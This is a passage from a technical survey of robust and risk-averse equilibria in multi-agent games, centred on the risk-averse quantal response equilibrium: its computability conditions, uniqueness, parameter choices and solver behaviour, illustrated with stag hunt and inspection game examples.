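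Uncertainty about transitions causes the same difficulty. Each player assumes the next states that are worst for itself, which in a zero-sum game are best for its opponent, so the players' robust values no longer sum to zero. McMahan and colleagues prove PPAD-hardness even for zero-sum games with only two states and two steps.

### Where methods still call a Nash solver

A sample bound doesn't include computing time. At every state and step, Shi and colleagues' algorithm passes the robust Q-values to an equilibrium solver. For a robust CCE or correlated equilibrium, this solver can be a linear program that runs in polynomial time, so the argument for a time-dependent CCE still holds when transitions are uncertain. For a robust Nash equilibrium, the algorithm needs a Nash solver.

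Li and colleagues' two-player algorithm also calls a Nash solver at every state and step, and they acknowledge that solving robust zero-sum matrix games is PPAD-hard in general. Their experiments use a standard solver on games with 50 states and 100 steps but only two actions per player, so each call takes little computation. The results support their sample bound but don't show how the method would perform with large action sets.

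Another problem is that games that run indefinitely without discounting may have no stationary robust Nash equilibrium. Roch and Wang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, study players who each maximise their worst-case average reward per step. They construct a three-state zero-sum game with no such equilibrium. In that game, a small change of policy can change which group of states the players get trapped in under the worst-case model, so the long-run average jumps. They prove that an equilibrium does exist if the players can get from any state to any other under every policy and every model in the set, and also under a weaker condition.

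They offer two algorithms for the first case. One solves a matrix game at every state in each round, and it converges to a robust equilibrium if it has a Nash solver and the game meets further conditions. The other needs no Nash solver. It uses a measure of how far the players are from responding optimally, which is zero exactly at a robust equilibrium, and runs gradient descent on a smoothed version of it. But it may stop where the gradient is zero and the measure is not, so the policies it finds need not be an equilibrium.

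### Planning for the worst nearby opponent

Lanzetti and colleagues address uncertainty about the other players with strategically robust equilibrium, in which each player maximises its payoff against the worst behaviour within distance β of what the others actually do. At β = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium. Once β is large enough to include all behaviour, each player uses a security strategy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff. The others' actual strategies must also be equilibrium strategies, so the range of behaviour each player guards against is centred on what the others play in equilibrium.

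The distance comes from optimal transport. To turn one strategy into another, we move probability between actions and multiply each amount moved by the distance between the two actions. The smallest possible total is the distance between the strategies. A designer can make decelerating closer to maintaining speed than stopping is, so that the family guards more against small changes in the car's behaviour than against large ones. If every pair of different actions is at distance 1, this is the total-variation distance again.

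The KL divergence would not protect the car. If the family always waits, any policy that sometimes crosses has an infinite KL divergence from the family's policy, so the car would never consider it. Optimal transport allows actions that the others never use in equilibrium. With three or more players, it also allows the others to deviate together.

Such equilibria exist under the same conditions as mixed Nash equilibria, including in every finite game. If players choose from a continuous range and each player's payoff is concave in its own choice, there is an equilibrium in which no player randomises.

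In the game with the car, suppose any two different actions are at distance 1 from each other. The equilibrium in which the car maintains its speed and the family waits disappears at β = 0.03, and one in which the car decelerates and the family waits replaces it. The new equilibrium is the only one for β between 0.11 and 0.65. From 0.66 on, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. Decelerating gives the car a higher average payoff than maintaining speed once 3% of families cross unexpectedly.

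### When caution raises payoffs

Lanzetti and colleagues find that caution can benefit all players even when everyone keeps to the equilibrium. One of their examples is an inspection game between a worker and a manager:

| | Manager inspects | Manager doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker shirks** | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| **Worker works** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

The first number is the worker's payoff. In the only Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the manager inspects half the time, which gives the worker 5 and the manager −2.5.

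Now suppose both are cautious, with β = 0.1. The worker is indifferent between shirking and working when the feared chance of inspection is 0.5, which happens when the actual chance is 0.4. Likewise, the manager is indifferent when the actual chance of shirking is 0.4. The two are therefore in equilibrium with less inspection and less shirking, and the worker's payoff rises to 5.4 and the manager's to −1.4. As β rises to 0.5, the manager's payoff keeps increasing, but the worker's peaks at β = 0.25 and then falls back to 5.

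A similar effect occurs when two people can each pay 0.4 for a public good worth 1 to each. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each contributes with probability 0.6 and earns 0.6. With β = 0.1, the probability rises to 0.7 and the earnings to 0.63. In a third example, a new bridge makes the worst Nash equilibrium slower for two drivers on a road network, and caution shortens both drivers' trips.

The stag hunt shows that this isn't a general rule. If a cautious hunter's partner hunts stag with probability x, the hunter plans as if that probability were x − β, so stag is the better choice only if x is above 0.5 + β. At β = 0.1, the probability of hunting stag in the mixed equilibrium rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which raises each hunter's payoff from 2 to 2.24. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare remain equilibria. But when β exceeds 0.5, hunting stag together, which would earn them 4 each, is no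 longer an equilibrium, and the only one left is for both to hunt hare and earn 2 each.

### Whether caution makes equilibria easier to compute

Gradient methods can easily approach some robust equilibria, but only in games with a helpful structure. *Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibria via Variational Inequalities* (Alizadeh, Farsi and Jalilzadeh, 2025) studies players who take the others' strategies as given but don't know the probabilities of outside events, such as changes in demand, that affect their costs. Each player adjusts its strategy to lower its cost, while an imagined adversary shifts probability toward the events that raise that cost most. The error shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of steps.

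This result requires the combined problem of players and adversaries to be monotone, a condition similar to convexity. Monotonicity of the players' own problem is not enough, although Alizadeh and colleagues say it is. For example, if one player's cost is an uncertain number times the other's choice, and the other's cost is always zero, then neither player can affect its own cost. The players' problem is therefore trivially monotone, but the combined problem is not. The condition is also restrictive in general-sum games, and the stag hunt fails it even without uncertainty.

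Lanzetti and colleagues need no such condition for strategically robust equilibria, but they don't get a fast algorithm. They rewrite the worst case as an adversary who may replace any opponent action with another, subject to a penalty proportional to the distance between the two actions. This turns each player's best response into a linear program. With two players, the equilibrium conditions have the same mathematical form as those for a Nash equilibrium, so existing solvers apply. Finding an approximate strategically robust equilibrium is in PPAD, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium.

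At a small radius, computing a strategically robust equilibrium is no easier in the worst case than computing an approximate Nash equilibrium. Suppose there are two players, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and any two different actions are at distance 1. If the radius allows a share β of the opponent's probability to move, a player's expected payoff changes by at most β. A deviation that gains more than β against the actual opponent would therefore also have a higher worst-case payoff, so the player's current strategy would not be robustly optimal. Every strategically robust equilibrium is thus an approximate Nash equilibrium with tolerance β, and the hardness results for small tolerances apply.

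Two-player zero-sum games stay easy to solve at every radius, because an equilibrium strategy already guarantees its value against any opponent and needs no adjustment. General-sum games also become easy when the radius is large enough, because players then use security strategies, which linear programming finds in polynomial time. Those strategies can be very cautious, like the car that stops for a waiting family. Lanzetti and colleagues conjecture that intermediate amounts of caution may make computation easier too. So far, caution alone has been proven to make computation faster than for Nash equilibrium only when it is strong enough to make a player ignore what the others are likely to do.

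## Combining risk aversion with mistakes: the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

Players can easily compute an equilibrium if they make enough mistakes, but how many they need to make depends on the payoffs. Nobody has proved that moderate risk aversion alone helps. Mazumdar and colleagues combine the two in the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) and show that, with enough of both, players can compute an equilibrium for any payoffs.

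Experiments with people also support the combination. *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2025), the published version of that work, cites laboratory studies in which models with both mistakes and risk aversion best predicted how people played, and neither alone explained it.

### Convex risk measures

A risk measure ρ turns an uncertain payoff X into a single number, where lower is better. It is a convex risk measure if it meets three conditions:

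- **Monotonicity:** if X never pays more than Y, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- **Translation invariance:** adding a sure amount m to the payoff lowers the risk by m.
- **Convexity:** the risk of a weighted average of two payoffs is at most the weighted average of their risks.

A risk-neutral player uses ρ(X) = −E[X], which meets all three. Mean minus variance, a common formula in finance, fails the first. It gives a coin flip between 0 and 10 a value of 5 − 25 = −20, lower than the value of getting 0 for sure.

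Föllmer and Schied proved in 2002 that, with finitely many outcomes, the convex risk measures are exactly those of the form

ρ(X) = max { E_p[−X] − D(p) }

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions p, and D is a penalty function. This is the dual form. In a game, the uncertain outcomes are the opponents' actions, and the penalty is D(p, π₋ᵢ)/τ, where π₋ᵢ is the opponents' actual strategy. A risk-averse player therefore acts as if an adversary could replace π₋ᵢ with any p, but had to pay for the difference.

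If D is the KL divergence, the formula gives the entropic risk measure, under which an uncertain payoff X is worth

−(1/τ) log E[exp(−τX)]

Suppose a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability 0.9, so that hunting stag earns 3.6 on average.

| Risk aversion τ | Worth of hunting stag |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3.60 |
| 0.1 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 0.23 |

At τ = 1, the adversary lowers the partner's probability of hunting stag from 0.9 to 0.14. Stag earns only 0.57 against this imagined partner, but the adversary's penalty adds 1.58, for a total value of 2.15. Hare is worth 2 at every τ because its payoff doesn't depend on the partner. The hunter still slightly prefers stag at τ = 1, but strongly prefers hare at τ = 10.

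### Risk and mixed strategies

A player can apply a risk measure to a mixed strategy in two ways. Under **action-dependent** risk aversion, the player computes the risk of each action separately and averages the results. Under **aggregate** risk aversion, the player first averages its payoff over its own actions, which gives one number for each combination of opponents' actions, and then applies the risk measure to those numbers.

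Suppose a hunter earns 4 for choosing the same animal as the partner and 0 otherwise, and the partner chooses each animal half the time. With entropic risk and τ = 1, always choosing the same animal is worth 0.68, whichever animal it is. Under action-dependent risk aversion, every mix of the two is also worth 0.68, so the hunter has no reason to mix. Under aggregate risk aversion, an even mix is worth 2, because its expected payoff is 2 whatever the partner does. In the dual form, aggregate risk aversion has a single adversary that must choose one imagined partner strategy for the whole mix, while action-dependent risk aversion has a separate adversary for each action.

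Mazumdar and colleagues call the aggregate version more conservative. It is more conservative in that it gives players a reason to hedge, but by convexity it never assigns a strategy a higher risk than the action-dependent version does. They focus on the aggregate version because it is easier to analyse, and most of the results below are for that version.

The hunter who mixes evenly still ends up with either 4 or 0. Aggregate risk aversion does not penalise this remaining uncertainty because it comes from the hunter's own randomising. Action-dependent risk aversion does not penalise a player's own randomising either. Without this restriction, an equilibrium may not exist.

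*When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers* (Fiat and Papadimitriou, 2010) studies players who dislike all randomness, including their own. It uses Crawford's zero-sum game, in which the row player earns 1 at Up–Left, r at Down–Right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose r is 2 and the row player values an uncertain payoff at its mean minus its variance. If the column player chooses Left with probability 0.42, Up and Down are each worth about 0.18, but an even mix of them is worth only 0.04. The row player therefore never mixes, and switches abruptly from Down to Up as the probability of Left rises past 0.42.

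The column player can exploit any predictable choice. If the row player always chooses Up, the column player chooses Right. The row player then does better with Down, so the column player switches to Left, which makes Up better again. The game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

Fiat and Papadimitriou prove that for strictly risk-averse players of this type, almost all games have no mixed equilibrium. When one exists, tiny random errors in how the players read the payoffs make it unstable with high probability. Only about 63% of random games have a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, and deciding whether a two-player game has any equilibrium is NP-complete for several such attitudes to risk, including mean minus variance. Brautbar, Kearns and Syed prove that, outside a class of degenerate games, a two-player game without a pure Nash equilibrium has no risk-sensitive Nash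 equilibrium. Every game has a risk-sensitive correlated equilibrium, which they attribute to the randomness coming from a third party rather than the players.

The entropic measure is an exception, because a player who applies it to all the randomness in the game is maximising the expected value of −exp(−τX), so Nash's theorem still applies. For convex risk measures in general, Mazumdar and colleagues need the restriction to guarantee an equilibrium. The restriction makes each player's cost convex in its own strategy, so mixing two equally good strategies never raises that cost, and the usual fixed-point argument works.

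### The definition of RQE

Adding the regulariser gives the full objective. Player i chooses its strategy πᵢ to minimise

max { −πᵢᵀRᵢp − Dᵢ(p, π₋ᵢ)/τᵢ } + εᵢνᵢ(πᵢ)

where the maximum runs over the imagined strategies p. Rᵢ is player i's table of payoffs, and πᵢᵀRᵢp is its expected payoff when it plays πᵢ against p. An RQE is a set of independent strategies in which every player minimises this objective, given what the others actually do.

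Every finite game has an RQE. As τ falls to zero, the definition reduces to that of a QRE. If ε is zero instead, it gives a risk-averse Nash equilibrium, which always exists but can be as hard to find as an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

The regulariser also makes the KL divergence more useful as a penalty. A KL adversary can't assign positive probability to an action that the opponent never takes, so it doesn't protect a self-driving car against the possibility that a family that always waits in equilibrium fails to wait. Players who make mistakes take every action occasionally, and the adversary can make those mistakes more likely. A loss of 50 with probability 0.001 averages 0.05, but under entropic risk with τ = 0.2 it counts as a loss of 15.7.

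### Why players can compute an RQE

The main proof replaces each player's imagined adversary with an actual player, so that a game with n players becomes one with 2n. With two players, the first player and its adversary have the costs

J₁ = −π₁ᵀR₁p₁ − D₁(p₁, π₂)/τ₁ + ε₁ν₁(π₁)

J̄₁ = π₁ᵀR₁p₁ + D₁(p₁, π₂)/τ₁ − ξ₁ν₂(π₂)

Player 1 chooses π₁ to minimise J₁, and its adversary chooses p₁ to minimise J̄₁. The last term of J̄₁ doesn't depend on p₁, so it doesn't affect the adversary's choice, but the proof needs it. Player 2 and its adversary have the same costs with the indices swapped.

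A Nash equilibrium of this four-player game contains an RQE of the original game. In such an equilibrium, p₁ is the worst case for π₁, and π₁ is the best choice against p₁. If player 1 switched strategy, its cost against p₁ would be no lower, and its worst-case cost would be at least that high. So π₁ minimises the original objective, and the same holds for π₂. Conversely, every RQE becomes a Nash equilibrium of the four-player game when each adversary plays its worst case.

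No-regret learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of the four-player game, and the players' average strategies in this CCE form a Nash equilibrium. In most general-sum games, the average strategies of a CCE need not form a Nash equilibrium. Two hunters who switch together between stag and hare are in a CCE, but they earn less if they play their average strategies independently. The proof for the four-player game has three steps.

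1. **Average the others' play.** With a player's own strategy held fixed, its cost is concave in what the other three do. Replacing their varying play with their average therefore never lowers the cost of a fixed strategy. Since no fixed strategy beats the CCE, each player's average cost in the CCE is at most what any fixed strategy would cost it against the others' averages. This step requires D to be jointly convex in its two arguments, and ξ₁ to be large enough that subtracting ξ₁ν₂(π₂) cancels the upward curvature of D₁/τ₁ in π₂.

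2. **Add up the costs.** In J₁ + J̄₁, the payoffs and penalties cancel, leaving ε₁ν₁(π₁) − ξ₁ν₂(π₂). The other pair leaves ε₂ν₂(π₂) − ξ₂ν₁(π₁). If the second pair has weight w, the total is (ε₁ − wξ₂)ν₁(π₁) + (wε₂ − ξ₁)ν₂(π₂). This is convex if neither bracket is negative, and some w achieves that exactly when ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁ξ₂. The total cost at the average strategies is then at most the average total cost in the CCE.

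3. **Compare.** By the first step, no player's cost at the average strategies is below its average cost in the CCE. By the second, the weighted total is not above. Each cost must therefore be exactly equal to its average in the CCE, and the first step then implies that nobody gains by deviating from the averages.

The argument resembles the one for two-player zero-sum games, where average play also forms a Nash equilibrium. Each player and its adversary have nearly opposite costs, so the four-player game has enough zero-sum structure for the argument to work, even if the original game has none.

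### The condition on ε and τ

The condition becomes simple for two combinations of penalty and regulariser. One is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π₂, p₁), with negative entropy. This divergence equals the negative entropy of π₂ plus a term that is linear in π₂, so the smallest ξ₁ that cancels its curvature is 1/τ₁. The other is the ordinary KL divergence with the log-barrier, ν(π) = −Σ log π, which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. The smallest ξ₁ is again 1/τ₁. In both cases, the requirement ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁ξ₂ becomes

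**ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ ≥ 1**

Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that two players who meet this condition can compute an RQE by no-regret learning, whatever the payoffs. If both players have the same parameters, they need ετ ≥ 1, so a temperature of ε = 0.5 requires τ to be at least 2. Only the product of both players' parameters matters, so a more risk-averse player can compensate for a less risk-averse one.

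The payoffs don't appear in the condition, whereas the temperature that guarantees a unique QRE grows in proportion to them. They can be left out because multiplying all payoffs by 10 has the same effect on behaviour as dividing ε by 10 and multiplying τ by 10, which leaves the product ετ unchanged. The equilibrium still changes, because players with more at stake make fewer mistakes and act more cautiously.

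The condition is also consistent with the hardness of computing Nash equilibrium, because it excludes the region near ε = τ = 0, where RQE approaches Nash equilibrium. A designer who wants nearly exact optimisation has to accept a large τ, and one who wants little caution has to accept a large ε. Zhang and Mazumdar describe the permitted values as an interpolation between two easy extremes. When τ is very large, a player's best strategy no longer depends on what the opponent does, and when ε is very large, the regulariser alone determines it.

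With more than two players, the requirement is εᵢ ≥ Σ ξⱼᵢ for every player i, where the sum is over the other players j and ξⱼᵢ is the weight that cancels the curvature of player j's penalty with respect to player i's strategy. If every weight is 1/τ, ten identical players need ετ ≥ 9.

However, the proof for three or more players requires the penalty to be jointly convex in the imagined distribution and in each opponent's own strategy, which rules out the KL divergence from the opponents' joint play. Suppose a hunter has two partners who both always hunt stag, and imagines exactly that, so the penalty is zero. It is also zero if both always hunt hare and the hunter imagines that. In the average of these two cases, the real partners each hunt stag half the time, independently, while the imagined partners always match. The penalty is then log 2, or 0.69, but joint convexity would require it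 to be at most zero. A penalty that compares each partner's action frequencies separately avoids the problem, but it lets the adversary coordinate the partners against the hunter without penalty.

For action-dependent risk aversion, Mazumdar and colleagues prove a similar theorem with stricter requirements on ε, which again don't depend on the payoffs. The proof starts from a CCE of the original players' risk-adjusted game, so the learners don't have to simulate the adversaries as separate players.

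### Uniqueness and stability

The theorem above guarantees that players can find an RQE, but there might be several, and a small payoff error could make a solver switch between them. Zhang and Mazumdar addressed this in 2025 by showing when the four-player game is monotone.

Let z list all the players' strategies, and let F(z) list the gradient of each player's cost with respect to its own strategy. The game is **monotone** if

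(z − z′) · (F(z) − F(z′)) ≥ 0

for all z and z′. It is strictly monotone if the left side is positive whenever z and z′ differ, and α-strongly monotone if the left side is at least α times the squared distance between them. With a single player, monotonicity just means that the cost is convex. The ordinary stag hunt isn't monotone. If both hunters raise their probability of hunting stag by 0.1, the left side is −0.08, because each hunter's move toward stag makes stag more attractive to the other.

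A strictly monotone game has only one equilibrium. At an equilibrium z, no player can lower its cost by moving toward another point z′, so F(z) · (z′ − z) ≥ 0. If z′ is also an equilibrium, then F(z′) · (z − z′) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (z − z′) · (F(z) − F(z′)) ≤ 0, which strict monotonicity allows only if z = z′.

A similar argument limits how far the equilibrium can move when the payoffs change. Suppose no payoff changes by more than η, and A₁ and A₂ are the players' numbers of actions. The change in payoffs alters F, at fixed strategies, by at most 2(√A₁ + √A₂)η, while strong monotonicity makes F change by at least α per unit of distance between strategies. The old and new equilibria are therefore at most

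2(√A₁ + √A₂) η / α

apart in Euclidean distance. This is the Lipschitz bound that no rule for selecting a Nash equilibrium can satisfy in every game.

To test for monotonicity, Zhang and Mazumdar average the matrix of derivatives of F with its transpose. Each player's payoffs enter the matrix with a minus sign through the player's own cost and with a plus sign through its adversary's cost, so averaging cancels them. The resulting matrix depends only on the penalties and regularisers, and it splits into two blocks, each linking one player with the adversary that the other player imagines in its place. For KL with the log-barrier, the test becomes 4ε₁τ₂ > 1 and 4ε₂τ₁ > 1, so the more cautious one player is, the less randomness the other needs.

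In 2026, Zhang and Mazumdar relaxed this by giving each player and its adversary a common weight in the definition of monotonicity. With suitable weights, a surplus in one inequality can make up for a shortfall in the other, and only their product matters:

**16ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1**

For identical players, this reduces the requirement from ετ ≥ 1 to ετ > 1/4. Suppose ε₁ is 0.1 and the other three parameters are 1. Mazumdar and colleagues' condition fails because the product is 0.1, and the unweighted test fails because 4ε₁τ₂ is 0.4. But the weighted condition holds because 16 times the product is 1.6.

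| Penalty and regulariser | Average no-regret play is an RQE | RQE is unique | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, log-barrier | ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ ≥ 1 | ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1/16 | ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1/16 |
| Reverse KL, entropy | ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ ≥ 1 | ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1/16 | Not guaranteed |
| KL, entropy | No condition on ε and τ alone | No condition on ε and τ alone | No condition on ε and τ alone |

The reverse KL divergence gives no Lipschitz bound because it can be almost flat in the imagined strategy, which leaves the game strictly but not strongly monotone.

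The last row covers the most familiar choices, a KL penalty with an entropy regulariser. No fixed ε is enough to make the game strongly monotone in this case, because as the probability π of an action approaches zero, the curvature of the KL divergence can grow like 1/π², while that of entropy grows only like 1/π. This contradicts a remark in Zhang and Mazumdar's 2025 paper that a large enough ε works for any of the common penalties and regularisers.

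Gonzales and colleagues go further and treat the equilibrium as unique by construction. They state a Lipschitz bound that holds whenever the regulariser and the penalty are strongly convex, which covers KL with entropy at any positive ε and τ. The stag hunt is a counterexample. At ε = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, it has one RQE in which both hunters choose stag 98% of the time and another in which both choose it 2% of the time. Strong convexity gives each player a single best response to the others, but whether the equilibrium is unique also depends on how the players' responses affect each other. A claim that an RQE is stable therefore needs a monotonicity condition or some other argument about the whole game.

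When the condition does hold, the improvement is large. With KL, the log-barrier and ε = τ = 1, the stag hunt has a single RQE, in which each hunter chooses stag 33% of the time. If the estimated hare payoff rises from 1.99 to 2.01, that probability falls by only about 0.002, whereas a Nash solver using risk dominance switches from always stag to always hare. The general bound is much looser, allowing the two hunters' strategies to move by 0.23 in total distance when they actually move by about 0.004. Two hunters who solve the game separately with slightly different estimates will also reach nearly the same answer. But each earns only 1.78 on average at the RQE, less than the 2 they would earn by always hunting hare.

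### Ambiguity sets as a special case

In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player plans for the worst opponent strategy within a fixed distance of the real one. RQE sets no such limit, so the adversary can choose any imagined strategy but incurs a penalty for moving away from the real one. Gonzales and colleagues show that the strategically robust equilibrium is nevertheless a special case of RQE. If the penalty is zero for every imagined strategy inside the permitted set and infinite for every strategy outside it, the player faces the worst case over that set. With ε = 0, the resulting equilibrium is the strategically robust one.

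The converse fails because the two measures scale differently with the stakes. If all losses double, the worst expected loss over a fixed set exactly doubles, since the same imagined opponent remains the worst, but entropic risk can more than double. At τ = 1, an even chance of losing 0 or 1 counts as a loss of log((1 + e)/2) = 0.62, while an even chance of losing 0 or 2 counts as 1.43. With higher stakes, the adversary gains enough from a larger departure to outweigh the added penalty. No ambiguity set that depends only on the opponent's strategy can therefore reproduce both numbers.

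The theorems about computing an RQE do not apply to these sets. Their proofs use the regulariser to cancel the curvature of the penalty, but here the penalty jumps from zero to infinity, and no finite weight on the regulariser can cancel that jump. Gonzales and colleagues note that their existence and stability results do not cover such penalties either, because those results assume that the penalty changes gradually. Lanzetti and colleagues prove separately that strategically robust equilibria exist.

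## Setting the parameters and solving one stage game

The theorems on RQE leave the designer to choose the payoff unit, the penalty D, the regulariser ν, and the values of ε and τ. Someone then has to compute the equilibrium and decide when to stop. The procedure below is for one stage game with two players.

1. Express all payoffs in one fixed unit.
2. Choose a penalty and a regulariser that the theorems cover together.
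3. Set ε by how much mistakes may cost, and τ by which departures a player should prepare for.
4. Check that ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ is above 1/16, which makes the RQE unique. If the solver is a generic no-regret algorithm, check that it is at least 1.
5. Let the players and their imagined adversaries adjust their strategies by gradient steps.
6. Stop when no player could improve its own objective by more than a chosen tolerance.

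### Payoff units

Rescaling the payoffs leaves the condition in step 4 unchanged but moves the equilibrium. If every payoff is M times as large, a player minimises

max { −M πᵀRp − D/τ } + ε ν(π)

Dividing the whole expression by M doesn't change which strategy is best, and it gives

max { −πᵀRp − D/(Mτ) } + (ε/M) ν(π)

This is the objective of a player with the original payoffs, temperature ε/M and risk aversion Mτ. The behaviour can change completely, as in this stag hunt with reverse KL, entropy, ε = 0.5 and τ = 2 for both hunters:

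| Payoffs for stag and hare | Equivalent parameters for payoffs 4 and 2 | Chance of hunting stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.2 | ε = 5, τ = 0.2 | 48% |
| 4 and 2 | ε = 0.5, τ = 2 | 2% |
| 40 and 20 | ε = 0.05, τ = 20 | Practically 0 |

Values of ε and τ copied from a paper therefore mean little without that paper's payoffs.

### Choosing the penalty and the regulariser

The choice is between KL with the log-barrier and reverse KL with entropy. Only the first comes with a Lipschitz bound, but the log-barrier can lose much of the reward when there are many actions. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and a hundred others give 0. At ε = 0.01, a player with the log-barrier chooses the good action only 10% of the time, because the barrier keeps almost 1% probability on each of the others. A player with entropy at the same ε chooses it practically always. The results differ even in the stag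 hunt, which has two actions. At ε = 0.5 and τ = 2, hunters choose stag 20% of the time under KL with the log-barrier and 2% under reverse KL with entropy.

Another advantage of reverse KL is that its adversary, unlike a KL adversary, can put probability on an action that the real opponent never takes. If a family always waits at the kerb, the adversary's penalty for assigning a 5% probability to the family crossing is only 0.05/τ.

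### Setting ε and τ

With entropy, the ε log N bound on the payoff lost to mistakes also holds for risk-adjusted payoffs. A designer with ten actions who will accept a loss of 0.1 can therefore set ε to 0.1/log 10, or about 0.043.

To set τ, the designer can start with a departure that the player should prepare for. Take a hunter who always hunts stag and whose partner does so 90% of the time. Let y be the partner's real chance of hunting stag and p the imagined one. A reverse-KL adversary chooses p so that y/p − (1 − y)/(1 − p) = 4τ. To make the hunter plan for p = 0.5 with y = 0.9, we need 1.8 − 0.2 = 4τ, so τ = 0.4.

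These two choices may not satisfy the condition, which for identical players requires ετ > 1/4. ε must be above 0.625 when τ = 0.4, and τ must be above 0.5 when ε = 0.5.

As with strategically robust equilibria, more caution raises payoffs in some games. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) analyses two robots that push an object toward a target at distance 1. Each robot loses half the square of the object's final distance from the target, plus half the square of its own force. With a KL penalty and entropy, each robot pushes with an average force of 1/(3 − ετ/2). Risk-neutral robots push with force 1/3, which is too little, because each leaves part of the work to the other. A cautious robot plans for a partner that pushes less, so it pushes harder. The robots' average payoff is highest at ετ = 1, where each pushes with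 force 0.4, and beyond that they push too hard.

### Running the solver

The solver works on the four-player game in which each player has its own adversary. In every round, each of the four moves its strategy a small step down the gradient of its own cost. In mirror descent, a common version of this update, each one multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−η × gradient), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

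In the stag hunt with reverse KL and entropy, let x be a hunter's chance of hunting stag. One round changes the log-odds of x, meaning log(x/(1 − x)), by

η [ (4p − 2) − ε log(x/(1 − x)) ]

and the log-odds of p by

−η [ 4x − (y/p − (1 − y)/(1 − p))/τ ]

The first bracket contains stag's advantage over hare against the imagined partner, and a pull toward an even mix. In the second, the adversary lowers p because that hurts a hunter who goes for stag, while the penalty pulls p back toward y. Suppose all the probabilities start at 1/2, with η = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and τ = 2. The first round lowers p to 0.45 and leaves x unchanged, and the second lowers p to 0.40 and x to 0.495. After that, x keeps falling as p falls.

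A player and its adversary have almost opposite interests, so simple gradient steps can make them circle each other. Extragradient reduces this problem by taking a trial step, measuring the gradients there, and using them to update the original point. Gonzales and colleagues state that extragradient's error falls exponentially with the number of steps in a strongly monotone game. Zhang and Mazumdar also give an exponential rate for projected gradient descent, which returns to the set of valid probabilities after each step.

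Zhang and Mazumdar also ran gradient descent on an inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to audit someone who may break the rules. In the Nash equilibrium, that person breaks the rules 60% of the time and the inspector audits 40% of the time. Gradient descent never settled without regularisation, but it did with KL, the log-barrier and ε = 0.2. It settled faster at higher τ, with fewer audits and fewer violations.

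The log-barrier's gradient grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so Zhang and Mazumdar suggest keeping every probability above a small floor. If the players' parameters differ, the weaker condition may hold only when one player and its adversary take smaller steps than the other pair. For KL with the log-barrier, with ε₁ = 0.1 and the other three parameters equal to 1, the second pair's steps must be between 0.25 and 0.4 times as large as the first pair's.

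### When to stop

To decide when to stop, the solver should measure how much each player could improve its own objective, including the penalty and the regulariser. Ordinary exploitability is unsuitable because an RQE isn't a Nash equilibrium, so exploitability can stay above zero even at the solution. In the RQE where both hunters choose stag 2% of the time, for example, a hunter could still gain 0.04 by never choosing it.

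The duality gap is an upper bound on that improvement and takes little computation. It is the player's cost when the adversary responds as harmfully as possible to the player's current strategy, minus the lowest cost the player could achieve against the adversary's current strategy.

With entropy, a gap of Δ also means that the absolute differences between the player's action probabilities and those of its best response add up to at most √(2Δ/ε). At ε = 0.5 and Δ = 0.0001, this total is at most 0.02, so the chance of hunting stag is within 0.01 of its best-response value. But being close to a best response doesn't guarantee being close to an equilibrium, as the next example shows.

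### The stag hunt at ε = 0.5

Under reverse KL and entropy, an RQE in which both hunters choose stag with probability x must satisfy

x = 1/(1 + exp(−(4p − 2)/ε))

x/p − (1 − x)/(1 − p) = 4τx

As in a QRE of this game, both hunters must use the same x, so there are no other equilibria.

Solving the second equation for τ gives τ = (x − p)/(4xp(1 − p)). The first equation gives x for every p, so each p corresponds to at most one positive τ, and scanning p from 0 to 1 finds every RQE.

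| τ | Equilibrium values of x | ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02, 0.56, 0.98 | 0.0006 |
| 0.19 | 0.02, 0.84, 0.95 | 0.009 |
| 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1 |

At τ = 0.05, the hunters can still coordinate on stag and earn 3.87 each on average. As τ rises, the stag equilibrium and the middle one approach each other, and they meet and vanish at τ ≈ 0.1995. Above that, only the hare equilibrium remains, in which each hunter earns 1.96. At τ = 2, even if both hunters chose stag 98% of the time, each would plan for a partner who chose it about one time in eight, so stag would seem to be worth 0.5.

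Both conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. For ε = 0.5, Mazumdar and colleagues require τ ≥ 2 and Zhang and Mazumdar require τ > 0.5, but the RQE in this game is unique once τ reaches about 0.2. A designer who knows the game can choose a smaller τ than the theorems require.

In this game, no choice of parameters gives a unique RQE in which the hunters earn as much as they would by always hunting hare. If the partner hunts stag half the time, a cautious hunter does so less than half the time, so there is always an equilibrium in which both hunt stag with probability x below 0.5. If the RQE is unique, it must be this one. Each hunter then earns 4x² + 2(1 − x), which is less than the 2 from always hunting hare for every x between 0 and 0.5.

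A solver can also stop too early in this example. At τ = 0.21, the only RQE is at x = 0.02, but at x = 0.905 a hunter could improve its objective by less than 0.0002. A solver that starts near stag with a tolerance of 0.001 may stop there and wrongly report an equilibrium. Repeating the run with a much smaller tolerance would expose the mistake.

### Testing the claim that an RQE is unique by construction

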